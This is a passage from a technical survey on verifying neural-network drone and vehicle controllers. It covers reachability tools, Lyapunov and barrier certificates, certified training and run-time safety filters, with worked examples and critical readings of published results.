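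Cai and colleagues had divided all combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells. They looked for crashes with 5,000 simulations per cell and tried to prove the remaining cells safe by bounding up to three control steps jointly. This left 3,868 cells with neither a crash nor a proof. In 120 hours on a graphics processor, CLIPPER proved 1,116 of them safe and left 2,752 open, more than a quarter of all cells.

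One of its three methods for closing a cell assumes that the car never brakes and checks whether drag alone would stop it in time, without examining the network. The car's dynamics are linear and have only two state variables, so a camera-guided quadrotor would be much harder to verify. The proofs also depend on generated images, like those for the taxiway, and allow only small variations in the scene.

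### A gliding drone with a tiny network

The whole flight can be hard to verify even when the network is small. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a network with only 11 hidden neurons that steers a simulated glider by shifting its centre of mass along its body. The glider is a few centimetres across and modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber.

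The model has six state variables: two components of velocity, the pitch angle and its rate of change, the horizontal distance x and the height y. The glider should follow the line y = −x, a descent at 45 degrees. The network sets a new position for the centre of mass every half second. It learned to imitate a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, a standard design that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The training data were 216 examples from nine simulated flights.

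The group checked the network by itself with Marabou, a verifier in the same family as Reluplex, and a limited set of whole flights with CORA. Ideally, they would have proved that the glider ends up close to the line from any start and stays there forever, but no available tool could do this.

Two of the properties for Marabou concern large errors. If the glider is more than a distance d above the line, the network must pitch it down, and if it is more than d below, the network must pitch it up. A useful controller would satisfy both for a small d. The smallest d for which the first property was proved was 46 after ordinary training and 30 after adversarial training, which exposes the network to the worst small changes in its inputs. The best of several networks trained directly on the desired properties reached 27. For the second property, the smallest d was 42 for every network. Kessler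 and colleagues judge these distances too large for the guarantees to be useful.

The proof at 46 may cover almost no real flights. The training data extended to a horizontal distance of 41.7, in the same units of length. A glider 46 above the line at that distance has a height of 4.3, which is about the greatest starting height in the group's CORA test. Since a glider loses height as it flies, it would hardly ever be that high at that distance.

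A third property required moderate commands near the line, and both networks the group tested on it failed. All the networks satisfied a fourth property, which required them to command the glider to pitch up when it was just above the line but diving fast.

The group also measured robustness around each training example. Marabou checked whether changing every input by up to ε could change the output by more than L*/ε, where L* is a number the group chose. A smaller input change therefore permits a larger output change, the reverse of Lipschitz robustness. The results are easier to interpret when sorted by the permitted output change:

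| Permitted output change (L*/ε) | Input change (ε) | Examples proved, ordinary network | Examples proved, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | timed out | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | timed out | 92.5% |
| 1 or more | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

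The 100% results provide almost no evidence of robustness, because every one of them allows the output to change by at least 1. The group scaled the states to run from 0 to 1 for this check. If the output is scaled the same way, it could hardly change by more than 1 whatever the network did. If the output is in physical units, a change of 1 is more than 150 times the width of the group's band of moderate commands, which runs from 0.184 to 0.19.

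The adversarially trained network does slightly better in the stricter rows, but those rows are inconsistent. With a permitted output change of 0.1, the ordinary network did worse for input changes of up to 0.0001 than for changes of up to 0.001, although the larger range includes the smaller one. The two percentages therefore cannot come from the same check on the same examples, and differences of one or two percentage points between the networks mean little.

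The glider's aerodynamics caused most of the difficulty in verifying the whole flight. The full equations contained so many nonlinear terms that CORA could not process their derivatives, so Kessler and colleagues had to simplify how the model calculates the angle of the airflow. Even then, the calculated sets tended to grow uncontrollably after relatively few steps. They limited the starting set to heights from 1.43 to 4.29, with one starting value for each of the other five variables. They then split this height range into smaller pieces and used time steps of 0.01 s. Some calculations still took more than eight hours.

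The glider had to be within a distance of 2 from the line after 20 seconds. CORA proved this for the adversarially trained network but not for the ordinary one. Kessler and colleagues caution that the two networks may simply differ in how well they imitate the PID controller. A wider starting interval in a second variable made the sets grow uncontrollably again. The model also has only two dimensions and no turbulence, which is a serious omission for a drone meant to be carried by the wind.

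### Training a policy that is easier to verify

The robot problem in the competition directly tests whether training can make such proofs easier. A robot starts about three metres from its goal along each axis and has six seconds to get there without touching a square obstacle. Two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, learned the task by reinforcement learning. One trained on single states in the usual way. For the other, the training algorithm represented the uncertainty in each state as a small set and adjusted the weights using the whole set of possible outputs.

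The second network was much easier to verify in continuous time:

| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 parts | 22 s, 25 parts |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 33 s, 225 parts |

CLIPPER showed the same pattern in the time-stepped model, taking 865 s for the first network and 106 s for the second. The likely reason is that training on sets discourages sharp changes in the output, which allows tighter bounds. In the example of the drone that halves its offset, bounds within 0.1 m of the straight line give a final offset of at most 0.2 m, and bounds within 0.3 m give at most 0.6 m. Five tools showed the effect, so it is unlikely to depend on one method of calculation. However, the comparison covers only two networks, and the competition does not report whether the second steers as well as the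 first.

immrax goes a step further by making the whole reachability calculation differentiable. A training algorithm can then find out how each weight affects the size of the reachable set and adjust the weights to shrink it. This aims at the quantity that the proof needs, whereas adversarial training only makes the network smoother in general. It also requires the program to repeat the reachability calculation during training, so it suits small systems best.

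A network with a proof can be less robust than one without. Another problem in the competition has two networks that balance a double pendulum. The organisers label one "less robust" and the other "more robust". Sasaki and colleagues report a proof for the less robust network and a violation by the more robust one, which had to satisfy tighter limits. The violation occurred within 18 commands when every starting value was at its upper limit.

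## Lyapunov and barrier certificates

CORA's proof for the competition quadrotor covers five seconds of flight. Covering a sixth would require more calculation, and the program's sets may be too large by then. A certificate avoids this problem with a function that assigns a number to every state of the drone. The engineer proves that, for every state in a region, this number satisfies a certain condition from one command to the next. The same argument applies at each later step, so the guarantee has no time limit.

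### What the two kinds of certificate prove

Let g be one step of the closed loop, so that xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ). A Lyapunov function V proves that the drone converges to a target state x\*, such as a steady hover. It needs a bounded region S around the target and a number κ between 0 and 1 for which

- V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in S;
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S;
- g(x) is in S for every x in S.

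The third condition keeps the drone in S, so the second applies at every step and gives

V(xₜ) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ V(x₀).

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero. With κ = 0.1, it is below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps. If V is continuous and zero only at the target, the state must also approach the target. S is therefore an invariant set, meaning that a drone starting in S never leaves it. It is also part of the policy's region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the drone converges to the target.

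A barrier function B proves that the drone never enters an unsafe state. For a fixed policy, it has to satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0.

B starts at or below zero and no step can take it above zero, so the drone never reaches an unsafe state. If there is wind or another disturbance, the conditions on g must hold for every disturbance in the named set.

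The drone that brakes before a wall has a simple barrier function. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres and v its speed, at most 10 m/s. Ten times a second, with no delay, the policy chooses to cruise if d is above 11.5 and to brake at 5 m/s² if it is not. Take

B = v²/10 − d,

the stopping distance minus the distance available. If the drone is past the wall, d is negative and B is positive. While the drone brakes, every metre it travels shortens its stopping distance by a metre, so B stays the same. A cruising step covers at most 1 m, so it ends more than 10.5 m from the wall, where B is below −0.5. B therefore never rises above zero, and the drone never hits the wall from any combination of distance and speed with B ≤ 0.

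The drone's stopping distance from the wall depends on where it started. The policy is safe, but the drone has no single target state, so no Lyapunov function exists to show that it converges to one.

### Why the checked range is not the certified region

Suppose a policy corrects a drone's sideways offset x too strongly, so that each step turns it into −0.8x. With V = x², V falls by 36% at every step. An engineer verifies this decrease for all offsets from −1 m (left) to 3 m (right). But a drone that starts 3 m to the right is 2.4 m to the left one step later, outside the checked range, where the policy's behavior is unknown.

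The usual remedy is a level set, the set of all states where V is below some number ρ. Here the largest level set inside the checked range is V < 1, which means offsets of less than 1 m. V never rises, so a drone that starts in this set stays in it.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, found a way to certify more. They allow the level set to extend beyond the checked range and keep only the part inside it, as long as the next state is also inside. For every x in the range, the verifier has to show that

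either V falls by enough and g(x) is in the range, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

In the example, ρ can now be 1.5625, and the certified region runs from −1 m to 1.25 m. A drone at 1.25 m moves to exactly −1 m, which is still in the range. Beyond 1.25 m the second alternative holds, so the verifier doesn't have to prove anything about the policy there.

The gain can be much larger with more state variables. If V is quadratic, its level sets are ellipsoids. The largest ellipse inside a square covers 79% of it, but the largest ellipsoid inside a six-dimensional box covers only 8%, and in eight dimensions it covers 1.6%. An engineer who requires the level set to fit inside the box therefore has to check a much larger region than the one being certified.

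### Care at the target

V is zero at the target both before and after a step, so the condition holds there with no margin, which is a problem for a verifier that works with bounds. For offsets between −h and h, the interval bounds are 0 to 0.64h² for the next value of V and 0 to h² for the current value. The upper bound on the change is therefore 0.64h², which is positive however small the verifier makes h.

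Li and colleagues deal with this in their 2026 tutorial by adding a small tolerance. In their code example, the verifier has to prove

V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 10⁻⁶.

This means V(xₜ₊₁) is less than 0.9V(xₜ) + 10⁻⁶, so V eventually settles at or below 10⁻⁵. If V is the squared offset in metres, the drone ends up within about 3 mm of its target. The proof no longer shows exact convergence, which few drones need.

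A trained network also rarely outputs exactly the command that keeps the drone at the target. If the policy in the example moved a drone at the target by a centimetre, V would rise and the condition would be false. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) prevent this in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* by subtracting the network's output at the target from every output and adding the correct hover command. Yang and colleagues do the same.

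Another solution is to leave a small box around the target out of the check, but a coding error can leave out much more. Yang and colleagues found such an error in the code of an earlier method applied to an aircraft model with six state variables. The code should have skipped only states in which all six values were below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Instead, it skipped states in which any of the six values was below 0.1, which make up about 47% of the full region. When Yang and colleagues ran the corrected code, it could not complete the training for this model.

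### Training a policy together with its certificate

For a linear system with a standard linear controller, a known equation supplies V. There is no such equation for a neural policy, so researchers usually train the policy and V together:

1. Start with a policy and a candidate V, which can be a quadratic function or a second network.
2. Search a box of states for counterexamples, where V does not fall by enough or the next state leaves the box.
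3. Adjust the policy and V to remove the violations.
4. Repeat, often enlarging the box, until the search finds no more counterexamples.
5. Run a verifier on the finished pair, and find the largest ρ for which it can prove the conditions.

Only the last step gives a guarantee, because the search in step 2 is a form of falsification.

Dai and colleagues used an exact mixed-integer solver for both the search and the proof. They compared adding the solver's counterexamples to a growing training set with adjusting the weights to reduce the single worst violation. On a quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane, both methods took about 16 minutes for a small box. On a full three-dimensional quadrotor, the first had not finished after five days, while the second took 66 hours on average. Dai and colleagues suspect that the first method fits the counterexamples it has collected and creates new violations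 elsewhere, but they do not consider the comparison conclusive.

Yang and colleagues replaced the solver in step 2 with a search that follows the gradient of the violation, as in an attack on a network's input, and needs much less computation. They also train the network to have small weights, which make it smoother and easier to verify. They run α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines linear bounds with splitting, only after training.

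### The two-dimensional quadrotor

The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables: horizontal position, height, tilt, and the rate of change of each. The policy must bring it to a hover at a fixed point. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave the policy only lidar readings (distances measured by laser) and required it to hold a constant height of 1 m above flat ground. Horizontal position and speed don't matter for this task, which leaves four variables: height, tilt, vertical speed and turning rate. A second network estimates these from the readings, and the four estimation errors are also state variables, which brings the total to eight.

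| | 2021, full state | 2024, full state | 2024, lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables in the proof | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Physics in the proof | Network with 14 hidden neurons | Quadrotor equations | Quadrotor equations |
| Hidden neurons in the policy | 10 | 16 | 16, plus 16 in the estimator |
| Lyapunov function | Network with 24 hidden neurons | Quadratic | Quadratic |
| Checked box: position | ±0.75 m | ±0.75 m | ±0.1 m (height) |
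| Checked box: tilt | ±90° | ±90° | ±36° |
| Checked box: speed | ±4 m/s | ±4 m/s | ±0.2 m/s (vertical) |
| Checked box: turning rate | ±158°/s | ±172°/s | ±36°/s |
| Computing time | About a day, including training | 1.1 hours for the proof | 8.9 hours for the proof |

The verifier checked these boxes, but the certified regions are smaller. For the 2024 policies, Yang and colleagues show the regions only as two-dimensional slices. They also report that both quadrotor problems were impossible under the older requirement that V fall throughout the box, because the gradient search always found a violation.

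Dai and colleagues' proof applies to a small network that approximates the quadrotor's equations of motion, because their solver could not handle the equations directly. To test the policy on the original equations, they simulated 10,000 flights from random states in a slightly larger box. The drone reached its target in 9,996 of them, compared with 8,078 for a conventional linear controller. The linear controller often failed because it commanded more thrust than the motors could produce.

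For their three-dimensional quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, the network imitated the original equations less accurately. V always fell in simulations that used the network's physics, but it sometimes rose in those that used the original equations. The drone still reached its target in every simulation, but a rise in V means that the Lyapunov condition is false for the original equations, so the proof does not apply to them. Transferring such a proof would require a limit on the network's error at every state in the region. Training minimises only the average error, which does not provide that limit.

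The 2024 proofs avoid this gap by using the quadrotor's own equations, but they still treat time in fixed steps and assume that only the starting state is uncertain. In the lidar problem, the initial estimate can be wrong by up to 5 cm in height and 18 degrees in tilt, but there is no wind or sensor noise. The six laser rays measure only flat ground, so the proof does not cover a step or a bush below the drone.

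Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of state variables still limits the method. Splitting a box in half along every variable produces 256 smaller boxes with eight variables and 4,096 with the 12 of a full quadrotor. The lidar policy is also far simpler than a camera-based one. Its input is six distances, compared with 4,096 depth pixels for Sun and colleagues' racing policy.

### Progress in training and verification since 2024

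A policy can pass every gradient search and still be hard to verify, because the search tests individual points while the verifier has to bound whole boxes. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) addresses this by using the verifier's method during training. Because α,β-CROWN's linear bounds are differentiable, this and related methods can adjust a network's weights to improve the bounds. The immrax tool applies the same principle to reachable sets.

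The α,β-CROWN team used this training method to create a quadrotor benchmark for the 2025 verification competition. The policy, V and the physics model together have only 275 parameters. The physics model is a small ReLU network that approximates the two-dimensional quadrotor's dynamics, so a proof applies to that approximation, as in Dai and colleagues' study.

Each of the benchmark's 80 problems concerns a random ring of states where V lies between c₁ and c₂. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of them and found counterexamples in the other 12. Kaulen and colleagues list no results for other tools, and α,β-CROWN's own developers proposed the benchmark, so the result is little evidence of how other verifiers would do.

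A proof for one ring covers only the steps that begin in that ring. V might stop decreasing closer to the target, so the proof does not establish convergence. To certify a level set, the rings would have to cover every value of V from ρ down to the target, or to a small tolerance around it. A single counterexample rules out this V as a certificate for any level set that contains it. The 12 counterexamples therefore limit the region this V can certify, but the quadrotor may still converge from those states.

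The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN can also discard parts of a box that cannot contain a counterexample. According to its developers, this more than halves the running time on Lyapunov problems.

Another benchmark in the competition, cersyve, tests barrier-type certificates. Its tasks have two to six state variables, and each problem combines the certificate, the policy, the physics and the constraint in one network. The verifier must prove that every state the certificate labels safe satisfies the constraint, and that no step from a safe state leads outside the safe set. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. NeuralSAT solved ten and PyRAT eight. CORA solved 11 but lost more points for one wrong answer than it gained from the rest.

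Such checks have also become easier to set up. In Li and colleagues' tutorial, an engineer writes the policy, the physics and V as ordinary Python code, and α,β-CROWN tries to prove an inequality about the result. Switching from a Lyapunov condition to another property usually means changing only a few lines. However, the number of state variables is as much of an obstacle as before.

### Stability does not keep a drone away from obstacles

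A drone can converge to its target and hit a wall on the way. Suppose that its position p and speed v along a line change every second to

p + v and −p − v.

From any start, the drone is at rest at the target after two steps. The function V = p² + v² + 2(p + v)² proves that the drone converges, because V falls by at least 20% at every step. If the drone starts 1 m from the target and moves away at 1 m/s, it is 2 m away after one second and at the target after two, while V falls from 10 to 8 to 0. If there is a wall in its path 1.5 m from the target, the drone hits it, even though V is a valid Lyapunov function.

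An engineer can rule this out by choosing a smaller level set. Every state more than 1.5 m from the target has a V above 3.75, so a drone that starts with V below 3.75 never gets that far. In effect, V − 3.75 is a barrier function. The guarantee covers a drone at rest 1 m from the target, where V is 3, but not the one that was moving outwards.

The method works well for a wall at the edge of the region. With a tree in the middle, the ellipsoid has to stop short of the tree because it can't bend around it, so it leaves out safe states on the far side. A barrier function with a more flexible shape, such as a neural network, can certify states on both sides, but it is harder to train and verify.

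### Reaching a docking port without breaking the speed limit

A reach-while-avoid certificate proves arrival and avoidance with a single function. The engineer names a set of starts, a set of unsafe states and a goal region, and looks for a function V that is never negative and two positive numbers β and ε such that

- V ≤ β at every start;
- V > β at every unsafe state;
- from any state with V ≤ β outside the goal, V falls by at least ε in one step.

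V starts at no more than β and keeps falling until the drone or spacecraft reaches the goal, so the vehicle never enters an unsafe state. V also can't fall below zero, so the vehicle reaches the goal in at most β/ε steps. With β = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 steps.

This form suits the spacecraft docking problem that no tool in the reachability competition could solve. The docking policy is already fixed, so training would adjust only V. The goal is a small region at the docking port, and a state is unsafe if the spacecraft exceeds its speed limit. Checking a certificate involves only one step from each state, so errors do not build up as they did in CORA's calculation. The problem also has only four state variables, fewer than Yang and colleagues' quadrotor models.

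The curved speed limit is still difficult to handle because V must exceed β at every state beyond it. The conditions stop applying once the spacecraft reaches the goal region. This avoids the problem of zero margin at a target point, but the spacecraft could then leave the region or break the speed limit. That may not matter for docking, which ends on contact, but a drone that must hover at its destination needs a further certificate.

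### A limit that covers many networks at once

Gu and Kumar (2024), in *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter*, first calculate how sharply a network may respond without endangering stability, then train one within that limit. The drone's command is the sum of a linear controller's output and the network's.

A drone whose linear controller halves its offset at each step illustrates the principle. The network adds a correction n(x), which gives

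xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + n(xₜ).

If the correction is never larger than L times the offset, the next offset is at most (0.5 + L) times the current one. Every network with L below 0.5 is therefore stable. If errors in the model can add another 0.2 times the offset, L has to stay below 0.3.

For the quadrotor, Gu and Kumar bound everything that the linear model omits, including changes in physical parameters within stated ranges. They repeatedly solve a linear matrix inequality, a condition on matrices that standard software can check, to find the largest permitted L, the gains of the linear controller and a region of safe starting states. They then use reinforcement learning to search for the best network within this limit on L.

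An earlier version of the method used a very loose upper bound on L for each network. Gu and Kumar use a tighter one, so more networks qualify.

The proof covers every network that respects the limit, so engineers can retrain the policy within that limit without needing a new proof. Unlike Yang and colleagues' proofs, it also covers parameters that vary during the flight. But the limit restricts how much the network can correct the linear controller, which may rule out the most aggressive flying.

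The proof also assumes that the controller knows the exact state and that the target remains an equilibrium for all parameter values. A steady wind violates the second assumption. If wind pushes the drone in the example 10 cm sideways at each step and the network adds nothing, the drone settles 20 cm from its target. Similarly, extra weight makes the drone settle below its target height unless the thrust increases.

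Gu and Kumar train their network to follow a moving reference and test it in simulation. But their stability result concerns convergence to a fixed point, so it does not by itself limit how far the drone strays from a moving path. "Safe" in the title means that the drone stays within a chosen region around the target. Avoiding an obstacle inside that region would need a separate argument.

### When no certificate can be found

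In the quadrotor studies, training changed the policy until a certificate held for it. This shows that some policy for the task can be certified, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know whether an existing fast racing policy is safe. To certify a fixed policy, the engineer can change only the certificate.

If the attempt fails, the policy may still be safe. Suppose the engineer tries the simpler function V = p² + v² for the drone that reaches its target in two steps. Starting from rest at 1 m, the drone first has to pick up speed, so after one step p is still 1, v is −1, and V has risen from 1 to 2. The counterexample is genuine, but it rules out only this choice of V. The earlier function, with its extra term, proves that the same policy converges.

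The search can also fail because training did not find a suitable V, the verifier ran out of time, or its bounds were too loose. Convergence to the target may also be a stronger property than the engineer needs. A policy that always settles 2 cm from its target has no Lyapunov function for that target, but it may still avoid all collisions.

To show that a policy is unsafe, an engineer needs a flight that starts in a permitted state and ends in an unsafe one. A counterexample to a certificate can suggest where to look for such a flight. Simulating the policy from the counterexample state shows whether the drone crashes, and a search can establish whether the drone could have reached that state from a permitted start.

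## Safety filters that override the policy in flight

When nobody can find a certificate for a fast racing policy, engineers can add a simpler component, a safety filter, and verify that instead. The filter checks each command in flight and replaces any that would take the drone out of a set of states known to be safe. The proof covers the filter, the safe set and the drone's physics. It does not depend on the network's weights, so engineers can use a network of any size and retrain it without a new proof. Marzari and colleagues caution that such methods shift the burden of verification without removing it. Someone still has to find the safe set and show that a drone inside it can always stay there.

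### Switching to a trusted backup

The simplest filter, called Simplex or run-time assurance, uses a monitor to switch control of the drone between the learned policy and a plain backup controller that engineers can analyse fully. On a quadrotor, the backup might brake and hover. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so its backup might circle.

For the drone approaching a wall, the backup is full braking, and the monitor calculates

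h = d − v²/(2 · 4.5) − 0.04v

from the distance to the wall d and the speed v. The subtracted terms are the stopping distance with the weakest braking in the training range, 4.5 m/s², and the distance covered during the longest delay, 0.04 s. The monitor forces braking when h reaches 0. At 10 m/s this happens 11.51 m from the wall, so the drone stops in time for every deceleration and delay in the range, even if the policy never tries to brake.

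As with randomised training, a real drone that can decelerate at only 4 m/s² still hits the wall. The filter works as designed, but it was designed for a drone that can decelerate faster.

The formula also assumes that the drone holds its speed until the brakes act. If the policy is accelerating at 5 m/s² when the monitor steps in, the drone reaches 10.2 m/s during a 0.04 s delay and needs a total of 11.96 m to stop. h has to include this gain in speed for the guarantee to hold whatever the policy commands.

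The monitor also needs a rule for handing back control. If the drone brakes harder than 4.5 m/s², h rises as it slows. A monitor that hands back control as soon as h is positive lets the policy speed up again, h falls back to 0, and the drone jerks between the policy's commands and the monitor's. Engineers call this chattering. Waiting until h reaches, say, 1 m makes the switching less frequent.

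### Correcting the command as little as possible

A control barrier function filter looks for the safe command closest to the policy's. It uses a function h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, the opposite sign to the barrier functions for fixed policies. Suppose the drone's state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. Given the policy's command û, the filter solves this quadratic program many times a second:

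minimise ½‖u − û‖² over u in U,

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

U is the set of commands the motors can carry out, and α is a positive number the engineer chooses. The left side of the constraint is the rate at which h changes. Under the constraint, h can fall quickly when it is large but cannot fall at all when it reaches 0, so it never becomes negative. Because the constraint is linear in u, a small computer can solve the program quickly.

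For the braking drone without a delay, h = d − v²/9. If u is the acceleration, the constraint becomes

u ≤ 4.5(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the policy may accelerate at up to 2.25 m/s² when h is 15 m. When h is 10 m, it may hold its speed but not accelerate. It must brake at 2.25 m/s² or more when h is 5 m, and at the full 4.5 m/s² when h is 0. The drone therefore starts to slow gently before it has to brake hard, and the filter does not change the policy's command if the policy is already braking enough.

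### Keeping a stopping plan ready

A predictive filter does not need a formula for the whole safe set. At every step, it searches for a short sequence of commands that meets three conditions:

- The first command is as close as possible to the policy's.
- The predicted states satisfy every constraint, for any model error within a stated bound.
- The last state lies in a terminal set, a region where a simple controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely.

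The drone carries out the first command, and the filter plans again. If the new search fails, the drone can follow the rest of the previous plan and then switch to the simple controller.

A filter that minimises only its next correction can cause chattering near a limit. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, minimised the corrections over several future steps and reduced chattering on a real Crazyflie by more than a factor of four.

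The plan has to be long enough to reach the terminal set. In a later simulation in *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) planned 20 steps ahead at 50 steps a second, or 0.4 seconds. The braking drone needs up to 2.2 seconds, or 111 steps at that rate, to stop from 10 m/s. A 0.4-second plan would work for it only if the terminal set included drones still moving at more than 8 m/s.

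### Where the safe set comes from

Whether a quadrotor near a pillar can still escape depends on its position, speed, tilt and turning rates together, and usually no simple formula gives the answer. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates it. Let l(x) be the distance to the nearest obstacle, negative inside the obstacle. The value of a state is

V(x) = max over all command sequences of [ min over time of l(x(t)) ],

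the closest approach under the best possible evasion. If V is positive, the drone can avoid the obstacle. For the braking drone without a delay, the best evasion is full braking and the closest approach is d − v²/9, so V is the same function as h. V also supplies a backup controller, which always chooses the command that raises V fastest.

Conventional programs solve an equation for V on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables, a trillion for six and 10²⁶ for 13. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) put the practical limit at about six variables in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*. They trained a neural network to approximate V for a simulated 13-variable quadrotor near a pillar half a metre in radius.

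A planner first estimated V at sampled states by trying random variations of a command sequence and keeping the one that stayed furthest from the pillar. The network then learned to match these estimates and to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, with training working backwards from the end of a one-second period. The final stage of training gave extra weight to states the network wrongly classified as safe.

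The table compares this method with three others. Volume is the share of states in a fixed box that belong to the safe set, estimated from a million states drawn evenly from the box. The box covers positions up to 3 m from the pillar's centre and speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis.

| Method | Safe volume | Passed a statistical check | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's estimates and equation | 93.69% | yes | 3.0 hours |
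| Equation only | 71.26% | yes | 1.6 hours |
| Planner's estimates only | 42.99% | yes | 2.5 hours |
| Neural barrier function | 51.70% | check not applicable | 6.0 hours |

The drone is already touching the pillar in 3.09% of the box, so no correct method could exceed 96.91%.

Feng and colleagues used conformal prediction to obtain a probabilistic guarantee. They shrank the learned set until, with near-certain confidence, at most 0.1% of its states were unsafe. This rate applies to states sampled uniformly from the set. A filter intervenes near the edge of the set, where most of the wrongly included states probably lie, so a policy that repeatedly triggers the filter could encounter them far more often.

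A one-second calculation can also miss a later collision. A drone flying at 10 m/s towards a wall 8 m away covers 7.75 m in the next second if it brakes at 4.5 m/s², so the calculation would classify it as safe, although it needs 11.11 m to stop. Feng and colleagues argue that in avoidance problems V usually stops changing after a short period, which is plausible for their very agile quadrotor. Their model leaves out wind and assumes the rotors can push downwards as hard as upwards, which most quadrotors cannot do. The result also covers only one pillar, and with two, the only way to avoid one may lead into the other.

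Feng and colleagues tested their method as a filter on a simulated race car, not on the quadrotor. Without the filter, the car's driving network, trained by imitation, crashed in all 30 runs after an average of 36 m. With the filter, the car completed all 30 runs of 25 seconds. This result is still compatible with a true crash rate of almost 10%.

### Filters on learned drone policies

The drone policy in *SIGN* (2025) learns to find the place shown in a photograph. Its training allows collisions because strict safety would have hindered exploration in narrow rooms. In real flights, a separate safety module protects the drone.

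*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a filter helps such a policy. The network, trained by reinforcement learning, uses depth images to fly through clutter and issues 100 commands a second. A barrier function filter corrects the acceleration to keep the drone away from the nearest obstacle point the camera has detected. The table gives results for 400 simulated flights at each speed, in eight layouts not used in training.

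| Target speed | Success without filter | Success with filter | Average speed without filter | Average speed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% | 3.03 m/s | 3.00 m/s |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% | 4.99 m/s | 4.90 m/s |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% | 6.99 m/s | 6.79 m/s |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% | 8.70 m/s | 9.00 m/s |

The filter slowed the drone by at most 3%. In complex simulated scenes it intervened in 13% of steps. Each calculation took 0.09 milliseconds on average and never more than 0.39, out of the 10 milliseconds between commands.

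Zhang and colleagues describe the filter as projecting commands onto a provably safe set, but a quarter of the filtered flights at 7 m/s and more than half of those at 9 m/s failed. A flight counts as a failure if the drone collides or gets stuck, and the group does not list collisions separately. The filter could still allow collisions because its program puts no limit on the acceleration, assumes that the drone produces the commanded acceleration at once, and considers only obstacles that the camera has seen.

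The group also made ten real flights at each of three speeds in each of four indoor layouts. One of the 40 flights at 5 m/s failed, as did three of the 40 at 7 m/s. The group did not repeat these flights with the filter off, so it is unknown how many crashes the filter prevented.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew learned policies on a real Crazyflie with a predictive filter running 25 times a second. The drone had to follow a figure-eight while staying within limits on position, speed and tilt. Out of a maximum score of 375 for following the path, a policy trained without the filter averaged 264, one trained with a penalty for breaking the limits averaged 312, and the best policy trained with the filter averaged 316. Training with the filter gave little advantage over a simple penalty in this test. The results do not include a count of how often the real drone crossed its limits.

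### Commands that the motors cannot carry out

A filter's optimization problem has no solution if every safe command is beyond the motors' limits. Suppose a filter assumes that the drone can change its speed instantly, and keeps its distance d from the wall at or above 1 m. With h = d − 1, the constraint limits the drone's speed toward the wall to α(d − 1). With α = 1 per second, a drone flying at 10 m/s reaches this limit 11 m from the wall, where it would have to brake at 10 m/s², about twice its maximum. With α = 0.45, the required braking never exceeds 4.5 m/s², but the drone has to start slowing down 23 m from the wall. Including the stopping distance in h avoids both problems.

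A quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2026), in *FastBridge*, simulated a filter that did not model this step. The gap between commanded and actual acceleration was small below 1 m/s but grew rapidly with speed. The filter in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) models the whole chain from rotor torque through turning rate, tilt and acceleration to position. It ran 250 times a second on a real drone's onboard computer and steered the drone around cylinders in three flights. A conventional controller supplied the commands that the filter adjusted.

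Even with an accurate model, the filter's quadratic program can lack a solution. To avoid this, designers can let the filter break a constraint slightly for a large penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this in their predictive filter, and *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) does it for simulated vehicles that control their acceleration. The filter then always returns a command, but the command may be unsafe. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulated training, about 0.2% of steps broke a constraint despite the filter.

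Tscholl and colleagues combine a barrier function filter with a backup controller that brakes and hovers, always keeping its commands within the rotors' limits. At every step, the filter simulates the backup from the drone's current state and adjusts the original command so that the backup's path stays clear of obstacles. If the optimization that computes this adjustment has no solution, the backup takes over. In four real flights with a conventional controller, this happened once in 4,092 steps.

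### Delay, wind and errors in the state estimate

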